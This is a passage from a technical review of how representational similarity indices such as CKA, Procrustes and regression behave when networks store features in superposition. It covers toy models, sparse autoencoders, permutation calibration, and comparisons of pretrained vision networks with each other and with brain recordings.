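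#### Regression

Regression needs latents from only one network. If the first network's latents recover the features, a linear map can mix them the way the second network's neurons do. As expected, the latents generally predict the second network's neurons better than the first network's own neurons do. Even perfect latents can't predict them perfectly in these toy models, because the second network's neurons pass their weighted sums through a ReLU.

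Predicting one network's latents from the other's mostly works worse than predicting neurons from neurons. Among the toy models, using latents improves the score only for those with 32 neurons. Longon and colleagues suggest two causes. Each SAE introduces errors, which add up when each network's activations pass through its own SAE. The larger sets of latents may also contain spurious or redundant dimensions, which the regression has to predict. The researchers think the same errors affect soft matching, but that neurons match so badly that even an imperfect SAE improves the match.

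The two regressions also have different targets, which makes their scores hard to compare. A neuron that mixes many features can be fairly predictable even if some of those features are not, whereas a latent for a single poorly recovered feature has no other features to offset the error. So a lower score between latents doesn't necessarily mean that the networks share less.

### Encoders trained for recovery

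Liu and colleagues had two concerns about their simulations with random encoders: independent encoders are the worst case for similarity, and compressed sensing guarantees that the features can be recovered but does not provide a practical decoder. They therefore trained networks in which an encoder matrix compresses 1,024 planted features into m neurons and a TopK decoder estimates the features from those neurons. Training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to reproduce the planted feature values.

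This network is called a supervised TopK SAE because the planted features are its training target. Either 32 or 64 features are active on each input, and the decoder keeps the same number. Each network was trained on 8,192 inputs for 200,000 steps, and the scores are averages over 50 random seeds.

The regression R² between the raw activations of two such networks falls as the number of neurons m shrinks, although both store the same features. The nominal recovery threshold is about 111 neurons with 32 active features and 177 with 64. Independent random encoders would have an R² of about 0.11 and 0.17, respectively, at these widths. Liu and colleagues report the downward trend but don't measure how far the trained encoders' R² is from those values.

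A low raw R² is more informative about the encoders than a low matching score is. The R² would be 1 if the two networks preserved the same m-dimensional subspace of feature space, so the trained networks must preserve different subspaces, as random encoders do. CKA, Procrustes similarity and the mean canonical correlation must also be below 1 for these networks, though the R² doesn't determine how far below.

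CKA between two runs can be low even when both preserve the same subspace. The runs may differ by an invertible linear map that the decoder undoes but that changes the distances between activations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that the training procedure determines whether these distances agree across runs of a linear autoencoder, because it selects which map the network learns. Tests on linear autoencoders confirmed the paper's main predictions, but several predictions failed for trained networks that don't meet the theorem's conditions. R² is therefore a poor substitute for CKA on Liu and colleagues' networks.

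#### Could these encoders have been related?

Liu and colleagues' data make it almost impossible for two trained encoders to be related, because all 1,024 features have the same distribution and count equally in the loss. Apart from chance patterns in the 8,192 training inputs, only the random starting weights determine which features overlap, as with the opposite pairs in the theory. Training can make each network spread its features more evenly, but it can't make the same features overlap in both.

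Longon and colleagues add some shared structure by giving each feature its own importance, so training favors storing the same important features in both networks. The networks' arrangements of features still match poorly. But in both experiments the features are uncorrelated and equally common, and Prieto and colleagues found that correlations between features help determine their arrangement, especially in narrow networks. The trained toy models therefore support the random-encoder theory for data with little structure, but they don't show how similar encoders become on data with more structure.

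### Recovering the latents with and without the answers

When Liu and colleagues predict the second network's neurons from the first network's recovered latents, R² stays near 1 wherever compressed sensing guarantees recovery. Some features are lost below the recovery threshold, and R² drops there. The low raw scores above the threshold therefore don't come from missing information.

The supervised result mainly tests the decoder. Once the first network's latents equal the planted features, they predict any network whose neurons are weighted sums of those features, however that network was trained, so the second network hardly affects the result.

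In practice, researchers don't have the planted features to train on, so Liu and colleagues also trained unsupervised TopK SAEs on a network's activations alone. The resulting R² is well above the raw score and somewhat below the supervised score, which it approaches above the recovery threshold. They attribute the gap between the unsupervised and supervised scores to having to identify the features from the activations alone.

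They don't make it entirely clear what the unsupervised score compares. For the supervised networks, they say they predict neurons from latents. For the unsupervised ones, they say they trained an SAE on each network and measured the R² between the two, which suggests they predicted latents from latents. If so, their result is better than what Longon and colleagues got for most of their toy models with the same kind of comparison. If they predicted neurons again, the two experiments agree.

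Having more predictors could slightly inflate the latent scores. An ordinary regression with 1,024 latents, fitted and scored on the same 8,192 inputs, would explain about 12.5% of the variance of an unrelated target, compared with about 1.4% for 111 neurons. Scoring on held-out inputs would remove this advantage, which is in any case much too small to produce a score near 1.

The setup also made the task considerably easier for the unsupervised SAEs. Liu and colleagues gave them exactly 1,024 latents, set k to the true number of active features, and used features that were uncorrelated and equally common. Nobody knows the right number of latents or the right k for a real network, and real features are correlated and vary in frequency.

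### What a latent-to-neuron score measures

The score from latents to neurons measures how much of the second network's activity the first network's features can account for. Suppose the networks store l₁ and l₂ features, share s of them, and the SAE recovers the first network's features perfectly. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the columns of the second encoder have roughly equal lengths, the first network's latents explain the part of the second network's variance that comes from shared features and nothing else. This gives

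R² from network 1 to network 2 = s / l₂.

In the other direction, R² is s/l₁. Regression on raw activations gives these same values when every feature has its own neuron, so a score of 1 in one direction can again mean merely that one feature list contains the other.

The scores in the two directions together give the feature overlap u, which is the square root of their product, s²/(l₁l₂). For the earlier pair with five and twenty features, the scores are 0.25 and 1, which give the correct overlap of 0.5. This result doesn't depend on the networks' widths, whereas raw R² between independent random encoders shrinks in proportion to the width of the predicting network. With perfect recovery, the two-way latent score would therefore meet both requirements for an index that tracks shared features.

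A useful index must score near 1 when two networks have identical features, and its score must fall by the right amount as the overlap falls. Liu and colleagues don't test the second requirement with trained networks, because theirs always share every feature.

Imperfect recovery can again cause a rank inversion. Suppose the SAE explains 70% of each feature's variance in a pair of narrow networks and 95% in a pair of wide ones. If the narrow networks share all their features, they score about 0.70, while wide networks that share only 80% score about 0.76. Recovery has to differ considerably between the pairs for this to happen. Unequal feature variances would also still distort the score, because the regression gives strong features in the second network more weight than weak ones.

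### How well do sparse autoencoders recover planted features?

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs under less favourable conditions. Its synthetic model stores 16,384 planted features in 768 neurons, with an average of 34 active at a time. Some features are active on up to 40% of inputs, others on a small fraction of 1%. Many form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, just as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Some features are also correlated. The features are still linear directions, which is the form SAEs are designed to recover.

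None of the five SAE designs tested recovered the features perfectly. Each latent was scored as a detector for the planted feature it matched best, using F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it catches. The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The network evidently represented those features in an accessible form, but the SAEs didn't fully recover them.

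The nominal recovery threshold in this model is only about 210 neurons, so compression alone doesn't explain the errors. One likely cause is that the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this because they expect SAEs for large language models always to have fewer latents than the model has features. When an SAE is too small, training favors mixing several features in one latent. Correlated features have a similar effect, and stronger correlations improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1.

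Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stored the same features in fewer neurons, their reconstruction improved while their recovery got worse. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that even the smallest group must reconstruct the input, recovered the features best despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Someone who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error before comparing two networks could therefore easily pick one that recovers the features poorly.

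Other quality measures are not much more reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same synthetic model and matched their latents' directions one-to-one with those of the planted features. The average cosine similarity of the matched pairs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. He then checked whether common benchmarks, which don't need the planted features, ranked the SAEs in the same order as this similarity.

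Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can classify a concept, followed the true ranking fairly well. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE classified single features with more than 99% accuracy, so that version of the test barely separated good SAEs from mediocre ones. Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting certain latents removes a classifier's bias, ranked 11 of the 35 SAEs above an artificial one that returned the planted features exactly. Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting latents harms only the intended classifier, had almost no correlation with the cosine measure at its standard setting.

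#### Two autoencoders on one network

SAE latents can differ even when the networks are identical. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when an SAE is retrained with a different seed. If two SAEs trained on one network share so few latents, a one-to-one comparison of latents between two networks will underestimate how much the networks have in common.

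*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs from 96 random seeds and finds that unstable features rarely reappear individually, but the subspaces they span do. Two SAEs may thus divide the same few dimensions among their latents differently. A one-to-one comparison of latents counts this as a difference, although comparing the subspaces would show that the SAEs largely agree.

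A sensible precaution would be to first train two SAEs on the same network and compare them. Their score shows how high the chosen comparison can go when the networks are identical, so the score between two different networks should be judged against that value rather than 1. This correction would still miss any feature that every SAE fails to find.

### The missing experiment

Existing experiments with trained toy models don't test CKA, SVCCA or Procrustes similarity over a controlled range of feature overlap. Longon and colleagues use soft matching and regression, and the overlap in their pairs depends on training. Liu and colleagues use regression to compare trained networks that all store the same features. They also vary the overlap and measure CKA in one simulation, but its encoders are random.

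Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) run the closest test with a known partial overlap in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one set of latents for two networks. To test it, they generate activations for two artificial models from 2,048 planted concepts. Each model has 51 exclusive concepts, and the other 1,946 are shared, so the overlap u is 0.97. They construct the second model's concept directions by applying a random linear map and a shift to random unit vectors. They do not train a network for either model.

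Their results show how a count of latents can be biased. The standard crosscoder tends to learn shared latents because these reduce the reconstruction error for both models, and it learns exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. A count of its latents could therefore overestimate how much two networks have in common. Reserving some latents for each model helps the crosscoder find more of the exclusive concepts, but it generally also labels more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable when looking for dangerous differences between models, but it would be a problem for anyone estimating overlap. They test only one level of overlap and don't calculate CKA, SVCCA or Procrustes similarity.

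As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to fill this gap. Toy autoencoders would be enough to do so. An experimenter could train them at several widths on chosen subsets of the planted features, so that the overlap between pairs of networks runs from 0 to 1, and calculate every index on both the neurons and the recovered latents. The encoder matrices would show which features each network had stored, and therefore the true overlap after training.

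The same matrices would give the correlation between two trained encoders after the best rotation, which the theory does not provide. Repeating the experiment with correlated features and unequal frequencies would show how closely related trained encoders become when their data have some of the structure of real data.

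## Statistical tests of the indices

An experiment that varied the overlap between toy networks would produce index scores and true overlaps, but it would still need a criterion for whether an index had passed. Ding and colleagues borrow one from statistical testing. They treat an index as a diagnostic test for whether two representations are essentially the same or importantly different. The index should be sensitive, so that its score changes when something important does, and specific, so that its score doesn't change when nothing important has.

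This does not specify what counts as important. Ding and colleagues judge importance by behaviour, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the activations. A planted-feature test would judge it by the overlap u instead, and an index can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

### Different seeds and deleted components

The specificity test assumes that two networks trained on the same data from different random seeds are similar. Ding and colleagues took five pairs of BERT base models, Transformer language models with 12 layers of 768 neurons, and compared each layer of one network with every layer of both. Projection-weighted CCA failed the test because it put layer 7 further from its counterpart in the other network than from any other layer of its own. By CKA, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes fell between the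 two, with layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers of its own network only when those layers were four or five steps away.

They suspect that different seeds mainly add noise to unimportant components, and that CCA gives those components too much weight.

The sensitivity test compared BERT's last layer with versions of it that had some principal components deleted, starting with the smallest. A deletion counted as detectable once it changed the similarity score more than a change of random seed did. A linear classifier, or probe, was also trained to predict the sentiment of a sentence from the remaining activations.

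CKA detected the deletion only after 97% of the components were gone, when probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes detected it after about 85% were gone, when accuracy had fallen to 70%, and projection-weighted CCA after about 55%, when accuracy had fallen to 75%.

CKA's result follows from the weight it gives to large components. Suppose a layer has 768 features of equal variance, one per neuron, and we delete 97% of them, leaving 23. The reduced layer's CKA and Procrustes similarity with the original are both 0.17, equal to the overlap u between the two feature lists. If the variances instead fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and we keep the 23 largest, u is still 0.17, but Procrustes similarity is 0.72 and CKA is 0.99.

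Neither test transfers directly to networks in superposition. The seed test assumes that a low score between two seeds is an error, which holds in a planted-feature test only if the two networks store the same features. In the deletion test, deleting a principal component of a compressed network removes a little of every feature instead of removing some features entirely. A 500-neuron network with 1,000 features, 8 of them active at a time, could lose 300 components and still be far above the nominal recovery threshold of 39 dimensions. Its feature list would be unchanged, so an index that counted features should not change.

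### Rank correlations with behaviour

The two tests above rest on intuition, so Ding and colleagues also built a benchmark. They take the most accurate representation in a set as the reference, then compute every other representation's distance from it and difference in accuracy. They report the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the representations by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy difference.

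The table gives Spearman correlations for the language models. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shared words. The last two rows use stress tests involving antonyms and numbers.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
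| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes is close to the best index in each of the first four rows, which is why Ding and colleagues recommend it. Models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed vary widely on HANS, and the HANS row shows that the indices partly capture this variation from activations on ordinary sentences. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that looked like a fault in Ding and colleagues' seed test therefore reflects real differences between the models.

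The correlations are high when the representations differ a lot, as they do between layers at different depths, and low when only the training seeds differ. The same pattern holds for image classifiers. For Procrustes and CKA, the correlations are between 0.36 and 0.51 when depth varies and at most 0.06 when only the seed varies.

*ReSi* (2024) extends this kind of testing to 24 indices and six tests on graph, language and vision networks. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) say it found that no index performs consistently well, and they report scores for the two prediction-based tests. Both tests compare ten networks that differ only in their random seed.

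CKA's correlation with the difference in accuracy between networks ranged from −0.20 for one image classifier to 0.48 for SmolLM2, a language model, and was −0.06 for BERT. The correlation ranged from −0.14 to 0.46 for Procrustes and from −0.30 to 0.40 for SVCCA. The indices correlated better with the difference between the networks' outputs on individual inputs. CKA's correlation rose to 0.48 for BERT and 0.52 for SmolLM2, although projection-weighted CCA's was −0.32 for BERT.

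These numbers are noisy. Ten networks make 45 pairs, and even 45 independent pairs would give a standard error of about 0.15. Because the pairs share networks, the true uncertainty is probably larger, and many of the differences between indices could be due to chance.

Khandait and Gerken's own index combines several layers of each network before applying CKA. On the two hardest rows of the table above, it raises the best correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 and from 0.12 to 0.20. They list these as Kendall correlations, but their figures for the older indices match Ding and colleagues' Spearman values, so the column labels seem to be swapped. The best choice of layers differed between tests, which may have somewhat inflated the result. An index that merges layers also can't show whether two particular layers store the same features.

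None of these benchmarks has a known list of features. A high correlation with probe accuracy is good evidence that an index responds to the information a linear readout can use, but that information is only loosely related to how many features two compressed networks share.

### Unrelated networks with high scores

Scores can also be high because the researcher used too few inputs. Suppose two networks each have p neurons whose activations on d inputs are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, so that they have nothing in common. The calculation is the same as for identical features stored through independent random encoders, with inputs in place of features, and gives

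CKA ≈ p / (d + p + 1).

With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks score 0.50. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a version of the formula for networks of unequal width, taken from a 2008 paper on matrix correlations, in which each network has its own factor, √(p/(d + p + 1)).

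Networks that share all their features can therefore get the same score as networks that share none. Two 100-neuron networks with the same 1,000 features score 0.09 on a very large set of inputs, and two with no features in common score 0.09 on 1,000 inputs. For the other indices too, the number of inputs affects the scores of unrelated networks in the same way that the number of features affects the scores of networks that share them all. With 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs, unrelated networks score about 0.10 on regression R² and 0.27 on both mean canonical correlation and Procrustes similarity. With 1,000 neurons and the same number of inputs, they score 1 on the first two indices and 0.75 on Procrustes similarity.

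Adding inputs lowers the chance score for CKA fairly quickly, to 0.01 at about 99 inputs per neuron. The chance score for Procrustes similarity is roughly 0.85√(p/d), so it falls much more slowly and reaches 0.01 at about 7,200 inputs per neuron.

Murphy and colleagues show how misleading this can be in neuroscience, where inputs are scarce. They compared two image classifiers with functional MRI recordings from three people who viewed 720 kinds of object. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the real data than when they shuffled which image went with which brain response, and for some brain regions the two scores were nearly identical. Without the shuffled control, a researcher would have reported a substantial similarity.

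Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA also responds to a general pattern in brain recordings, because shuffled recordings and random numbers of the same size give different scores. A simpler explanation, that neurons or voxels are correlated, may be enough. Correlation concentrates their variance in fewer effective dimensions, and the chance score depends on the number of these dimensions, not on the number of columns.

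#### The debiased estimator

Most of the chance score comes from pairing each input with itself. The inner product of an input's activations with themselves is always positive, so the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ have the same sign whatever the networks store. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased estimator that leaves these pairings out, which Kornblith and colleagues had already added to an updated version of their paper.

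It starts by setting the diagonal of each input-by-input matrix to zero. If a is the resulting matrix for one network, the centered entry for inputs i and j is

ãᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − (row sum of i)/(d − 2) − (column sum of j)/(d − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((d − 1)(d − 2)),

and the diagonal stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine similarity between the two centered matrices. It can be negative, and it is close to zero for unrelated networks of any width. On the brain data, it was near zero for shuffled and random data and positive for some of the real MRI data. It also recovered the known match between early visual areas and early layers of the classifiers, which ordinary CKA had obscured.

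The correction does not remove all the bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. Each of the three quantities in CKA's formula can be estimated without bias, but their ratio can't. If the neurons are a sample from a larger population, pairing a neuron with itself adds a second bias, which Chun and colleagues' estimator was designed to reduce.

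Xiong and colleagues therefore study a distance based on a difference instead of a ratio. They average each input-by-input matrix over neurons and take the squared norm of the difference between the matrices, leaving out terms that pair an input or a neuron with itself. This distance can be estimated without bias, and the estimate's error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are.

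Suppose the features in the toy model are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the encoders have independent Gaussian entries with variance 1. The expected squared distance is then l₁ + l₂ − 2s, the number of features that only one of the networks stores. It doesn't depend on width, but it does depend on scale. Doubling one network's activations would make the count wrong, and the entries of trained encoders don't have a known variance.

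### Outliers

A few unusual inputs can change a score as much as having too few inputs. Murphy and colleagues recount that Davari and colleagues showed, in 2023 and in earlier work, that moving a subset of the activations can give CKA almost any value without changing what the network does.

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, ran a simpler test. They moved 2% of the points in each of two sets of activations in random directions and compared the result with the original. One set was synthetic, with 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, and the other had 10,000 points from an image classifier. As the displacement grew, CKA fell to nearly zero in both sets, although 98% of the points had not moved. SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA fell much less.

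Displacing 2% of the inputs along one direction amounts to planting a feature that is active on 2% of inputs. If two networks share 1,000 features and only one of them stores this extra feature, the overlap u is 0.9995, but CKA can still approach zero if the extra feature is strong enough for its variance to dominate. The outlier test is therefore a version of the strong-feature problem, and planted-feature experiments with rare, high-valued features will have the same problem even if no one adds outliers.

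Soares and colleagues propose the triplet similarity index, which uses only the order of distances. They pick three inputs and check in each network whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. The index is the share of such triplets on which the networks agree. Unrelated networks score about 0.5 regardless of width or number of inputs, and moving 2% of the points can lower the score by at most about 6 percentage points.

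The fixed baseline makes the index more robust, but the index still doesn't measure how many features two networks share. Compression distorts distances differently in two independent encoders, so two networks with identical features would still give different results on some triplets. Soares and colleagues don't test the index on networks in superposition.

### Permutation calibration

Debiasing has to be worked out separately for each index. Gröger and colleagues propose a general method that measures the chance score directly by repeatedly shuffling the inputs of one network.

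1. Compute the score s for the correctly matched inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in the first network is paired with a random input in the second, and recompute the score. Repeat this K times. In their synthetic tests, K is 200.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s. Take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
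4. Compute a p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1). With 200 shuffles, it can't be lower than about 0.005.
5. Rescale the score to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and replace negative values with zero.

The rescaling maps the threshold τ to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. For example, if two networks have a raw CKA of 0.60 and τ is 0.51, the calibrated score is 0.09/0.49, or about 0.18.

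Many researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the highest score. This inflates the result further, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, and deeper networks provide more scores. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the maximum score, and calibrate the observed maximum against these shuffled maxima. In their simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave unrelated networks scores that rose with depth.

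The method kept false positives at or below 5% in tests with independent data. For CKA, it closely matched the analytical correction. Its guarantee requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that any shuffle would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. Independently generated planted data meet this condition. Clustered inputs, such as several photographs of the same object, need shuffles that keep the clusters intact.

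#### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that networks converge on a common representation as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. After calibration, CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

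Scores based on nearest neighbours hardly changed. Mutual k-nearest neighbours, the average share of an input's k closest inputs that the two networks have in common, kept a correlation with capability near 0.85. Its chance score is only k/(d − 1), about 0.01 here, so there was little to correct. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on global geometry.

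*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds an index that ignores exact distances but is meant to be global. For each network, it connects the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins them all, and then counts the links that the two networks share.

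The same 204 pairs, again tested with 500 shuffles, all scored above chance on both the neighbour index and the tree index, and both scores generally rose with capability. You et al. then required the two networks to agree on the lengths of the shared links as well. As they tightened this requirement, both scores fell at nearly the same rate, to about 6% of their original values at a moderate setting, and the trend with capability flattened. They conclude that the use of exact distances matters, not whether an index is local or global.

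The second half of their argument is convincing, but the tree index is less global than it sounds. An input's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. This may explain much of the rank correlation of 0.968 between the two indices.

### What a shuffled null can't rule out

Shuffling destroys every relationship between two networks' activations, so a score above the threshold is evidence that the activations are related, but not that the networks share features. The two networks in the daylight example share no features, but their features are correlated. With 1,000 inputs, their CKA is 0.81 and the shuffled average is about 0.02, so they would get the lowest possible p-value and a calibrated score of about 0.8.

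A much smaller correlation would also be enough to pass the test. If every two of the 200 features had a correlation of 0.02, the raw CKA on 1,000 inputs would be about 0.12, and the shuffled scores would be about 0.09 with very little spread. The two networks would pass again, although their calibrated score would be only about 0.04. Using more inputs makes such passes more likely, because the test then detects even weaker relationships. Almost any two networks that process the same photographs or sentences should therefore pass, whether or not they share features.

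Calibration doesn't correct for compression either. For example, two 100-neuron networks that store the same 1,000 features through independent Gaussian encoders have a raw CKA of about 0.17 on 1,000 inputs, which shuffling lowers to about 0.08. The calibrated score is 0.09, the same as the raw score with unlimited inputs. Calibration has removed the effect of having too few inputs, as intended, but the score is still low because of compression. Xiong and colleagues make the related criticism that an empirical zero point does not account for bias from sampling inputs and neurons.

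Calibration also does not remove rank inversions. With enough inputs, the threshold approaches zero and the calibrated scores approach the raw ones, so a wide pair that shares half its features still outscores a narrow pair that shares all of them.

Gröger and colleagues define their null hypothesis as the absence of any relationship. They say similarity has no ground-truth scale, though in a toy model the planted features provide one.

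### Controls for a planted-feature test

An experimenter who knows the feature lists can build comparisons that shuffling can't provide, and the table lists the main ones. Unless otherwise noted, the CKA values are expected scores for uncorrelated features of equal variance and independent Gaussian encoders with 1,000 features each.

| Control | Result if the index tracks shared features | Linear CKA |
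|---|---|---|
| Identical pair, u = 1 | The same score at every width | 0.09 with 100 neurons, 0.47 with 900 |
| Disjoint pair, u = 0 | The lowest score, even if features are correlated | 0 if uncorrelated; 0.81 in the daylight example |
| Uncompressed pair | A score that rises with u | Equal to u |
| Shuffled inputs | The chance score, ideally 0 | 0.08 with 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs; near 0 if debiased |
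| Rank correlation with u, one width | 1 | 1 |
| Rank correlation with u, several widths | 1 | 0.32 |

The identical pair should be two encoders that were trained or drawn separately, because comparing a network with itself gives a score of 1 on every index in the first table of formulas and tests nothing. If the encoders are trained, the experimenter has to confirm that u is 1.

The disjoint pair has to use the same data as the other pairs, with the same correlations and frequencies, and should have the same width as the pair under test. Running the disjoint pair once with correlated features and once without shows how much of a score comes from the data rather than from the networks' feature lists.

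The uncompressed pair needs one neuron per feature, or at least feature directions that are at right angles and of equal length. Square random encoders are unsuitable because two of them score only 0.50 even when their features are identical. If an index fails on the uncompressed pair, compression can't be the cause, and the likely causes are unequal variance or correlated features.

Shuffling the inputs gives the chance score for the exact number of neurons and inputs in the experiment. When features are correlated, the disjoint pair can't replace this control because its score reflects both chance and a real relationship.

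The first two controls can also serve as the ends of a scale. If a pair of networks scores s, and a disjoint and an identical pair of the same width score s₀ and s₁, the rescaled score is

(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀).

For CKA with independent Gaussian encoders, the rescaled score equals u at every width, provided that all the networks store the same number of features. It also equals u in the uncompressed daylight example, where the raw score ranges only from 0.81 to 1. Under heavy compression, rescaled Procrustes similarity would equal the square root of u, which still increases with u. No experimenter could build the reference pairs for a network with unknown features, so the rescaling can help explain why an index fails but is not practical for correcting its scores in everyday use.

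The rank correlation with the overlap u needs to be reported both at each width and over all widths together. In the earlier grid of three overlaps and three widths, CKA's Spearman correlation with overlap is 1 at any single width. Over all nine pairs, it is only 0.32, while CKA's correlation with width is 0.95. An experiment that used only one width, or averaged the correlations for each width, would have reported a correlation of 1 with overlap.

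The experimenter should repeat each cell of such a grid with new encoders and a new pair of networks each time. If the same ten networks appear in 45 pairs, as in the ReSi tests, the pairs are not independent and the usual p-values for a rank correlation are too small. Toy networks take so little compute to train that the experimenter can avoid reusing them.

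## Pretrained networks, whose features are unknown

Nobody knows the feature list of a pretrained network, so researchers can't check a similarity score against the true overlap u. They can instead test indirectly whether superposition lowers the scores of raw activations. If it does, separating the features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and comparing the recovered latents should give higher scores.

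A higher score supports the superposition account only if nothing else about the SAE would have raised it. A lower score doesn't refute the account, because an SAE that recovers features poorly can lower the score even when both networks are in superposition.

### Image classifiers that differ only in their seed

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, after testing toy models, Longon and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and two of ViT-B/16, a Transformer, to classify ImageNet photographs. The copies of each network differed only in their random seed. They then trained a separate TopK SAE on an intermediate layer and on a deep layer of every copy, and compared the copies on 50,000 other images using soft matching.

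Using latents instead of neurons lowered the score at ResNet50's intermediate layer and raised it at the deeper one. In ViT-B/16, the score rose at both layers, and more at the deeper one. Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers process more complex and sparser features, which are better suited to superposition. ResNet50's intermediate layer may already keep its features separate enough that SAE errors outweigh any benefit of using latents. This may be right, but they initially predict only that the score should rise, and they don't measure feature sparsity at either depth.

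Rotation could explain part of the rise in ViT-B/16. The SAEs for that network used the output of a Transformer MLP block, which ends in a linear map. No neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity directly follows that map to tie features to particular neurons, so two copies of the network could represent the same features in orthogonal directions but rotate them differently. Soft matching would then give the neurons a low score and the latents a higher one, even without superposition. The ResNet50 layers are less free to rotate because each feeds into a ReLU, and the only drop in the score occurred in that network.

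Regression avoids this problem because a linear map can undo a rotation. Predicting one copy's neurons from the other copy's SAE latents generally gave a higher regression score than predicting them from the other copy's neurons. But predicting latents from latents gave a lower score than predicting neurons from neurons for all the pretrained pairs and most of the toy models.

### Predicting the visual cortex

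Longon and colleagues also used the two classifiers to predict brain activity in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains functional MRI recordings of people looking at photographs. They used recordings of the higher-level ventral visual cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, from the four participants who saw all their 10,000 images three times. Each participant's recording covers 7,000 to 9,000 voxels (small volumes of tissue) in this region.

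Replacing the neurons of a late layer with SAE latents improved linear prediction of voxel responses by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16. These figures come from one participant, and the other three showed similar patterns. The SAEs learned only from the classifiers' activations, so the improvement can't come from fitting the SAEs to brain data.

The result may not be due to superposition. Longon and colleagues concede that the SAE may construct new representations instead of separating existing features. The result may also be specific to linear prediction, since *Only Brains Align with Brains* points out that rankings of models by brain similarity depend on the measure used.

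### DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues compared two pretrained vision networks, DINO, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. For each pair of layers, they trained SAEs on 40,000 ImageNet images, with twice as many latents as neurons and 64 latents active at a time. On 10,000 other images, they predicted one layer's activations first from the other layer's neurons and then from its latents, and correlated the predictions with the true activations. Their abstract mentions language models, but the experiments cover only vision.

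They report 630 layer pairs and 1,260 data points, presumably one for each direction of prediction. For most of the points, latents give a higher correlation than neurons.

The number of pairs, 630, suggests that many of them compare activations within a single network. CLIP contributes two sets of activations per layer and DINO one. If each network has 12 layers, that makes 36 sets, which form 630 pairs. Only 288 of these would match CLIP with DINO, and the other 342 would match two sets from the same network. Comparing only corresponding layers of the two networks, as the main text describes, would give far fewer pairs. If 630 is the right count, more than half of the points compare parts of the same network, where a later layer is a nonlinear function of an earlier one whether or not either is in superposition.

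### What else could raise the score

An SAE reconstructs a network's neuron activations as weighted sums of the SAE's latents. Any linear prediction from the neurons can therefore also be made from the latents, apart from the reconstruction error. With enough data and a good SAE, the latents should rarely predict much worse than the neurons. They should predict better whenever the target depends nonlinearly on the neurons, because each latent is a nonlinear function of the neurons.

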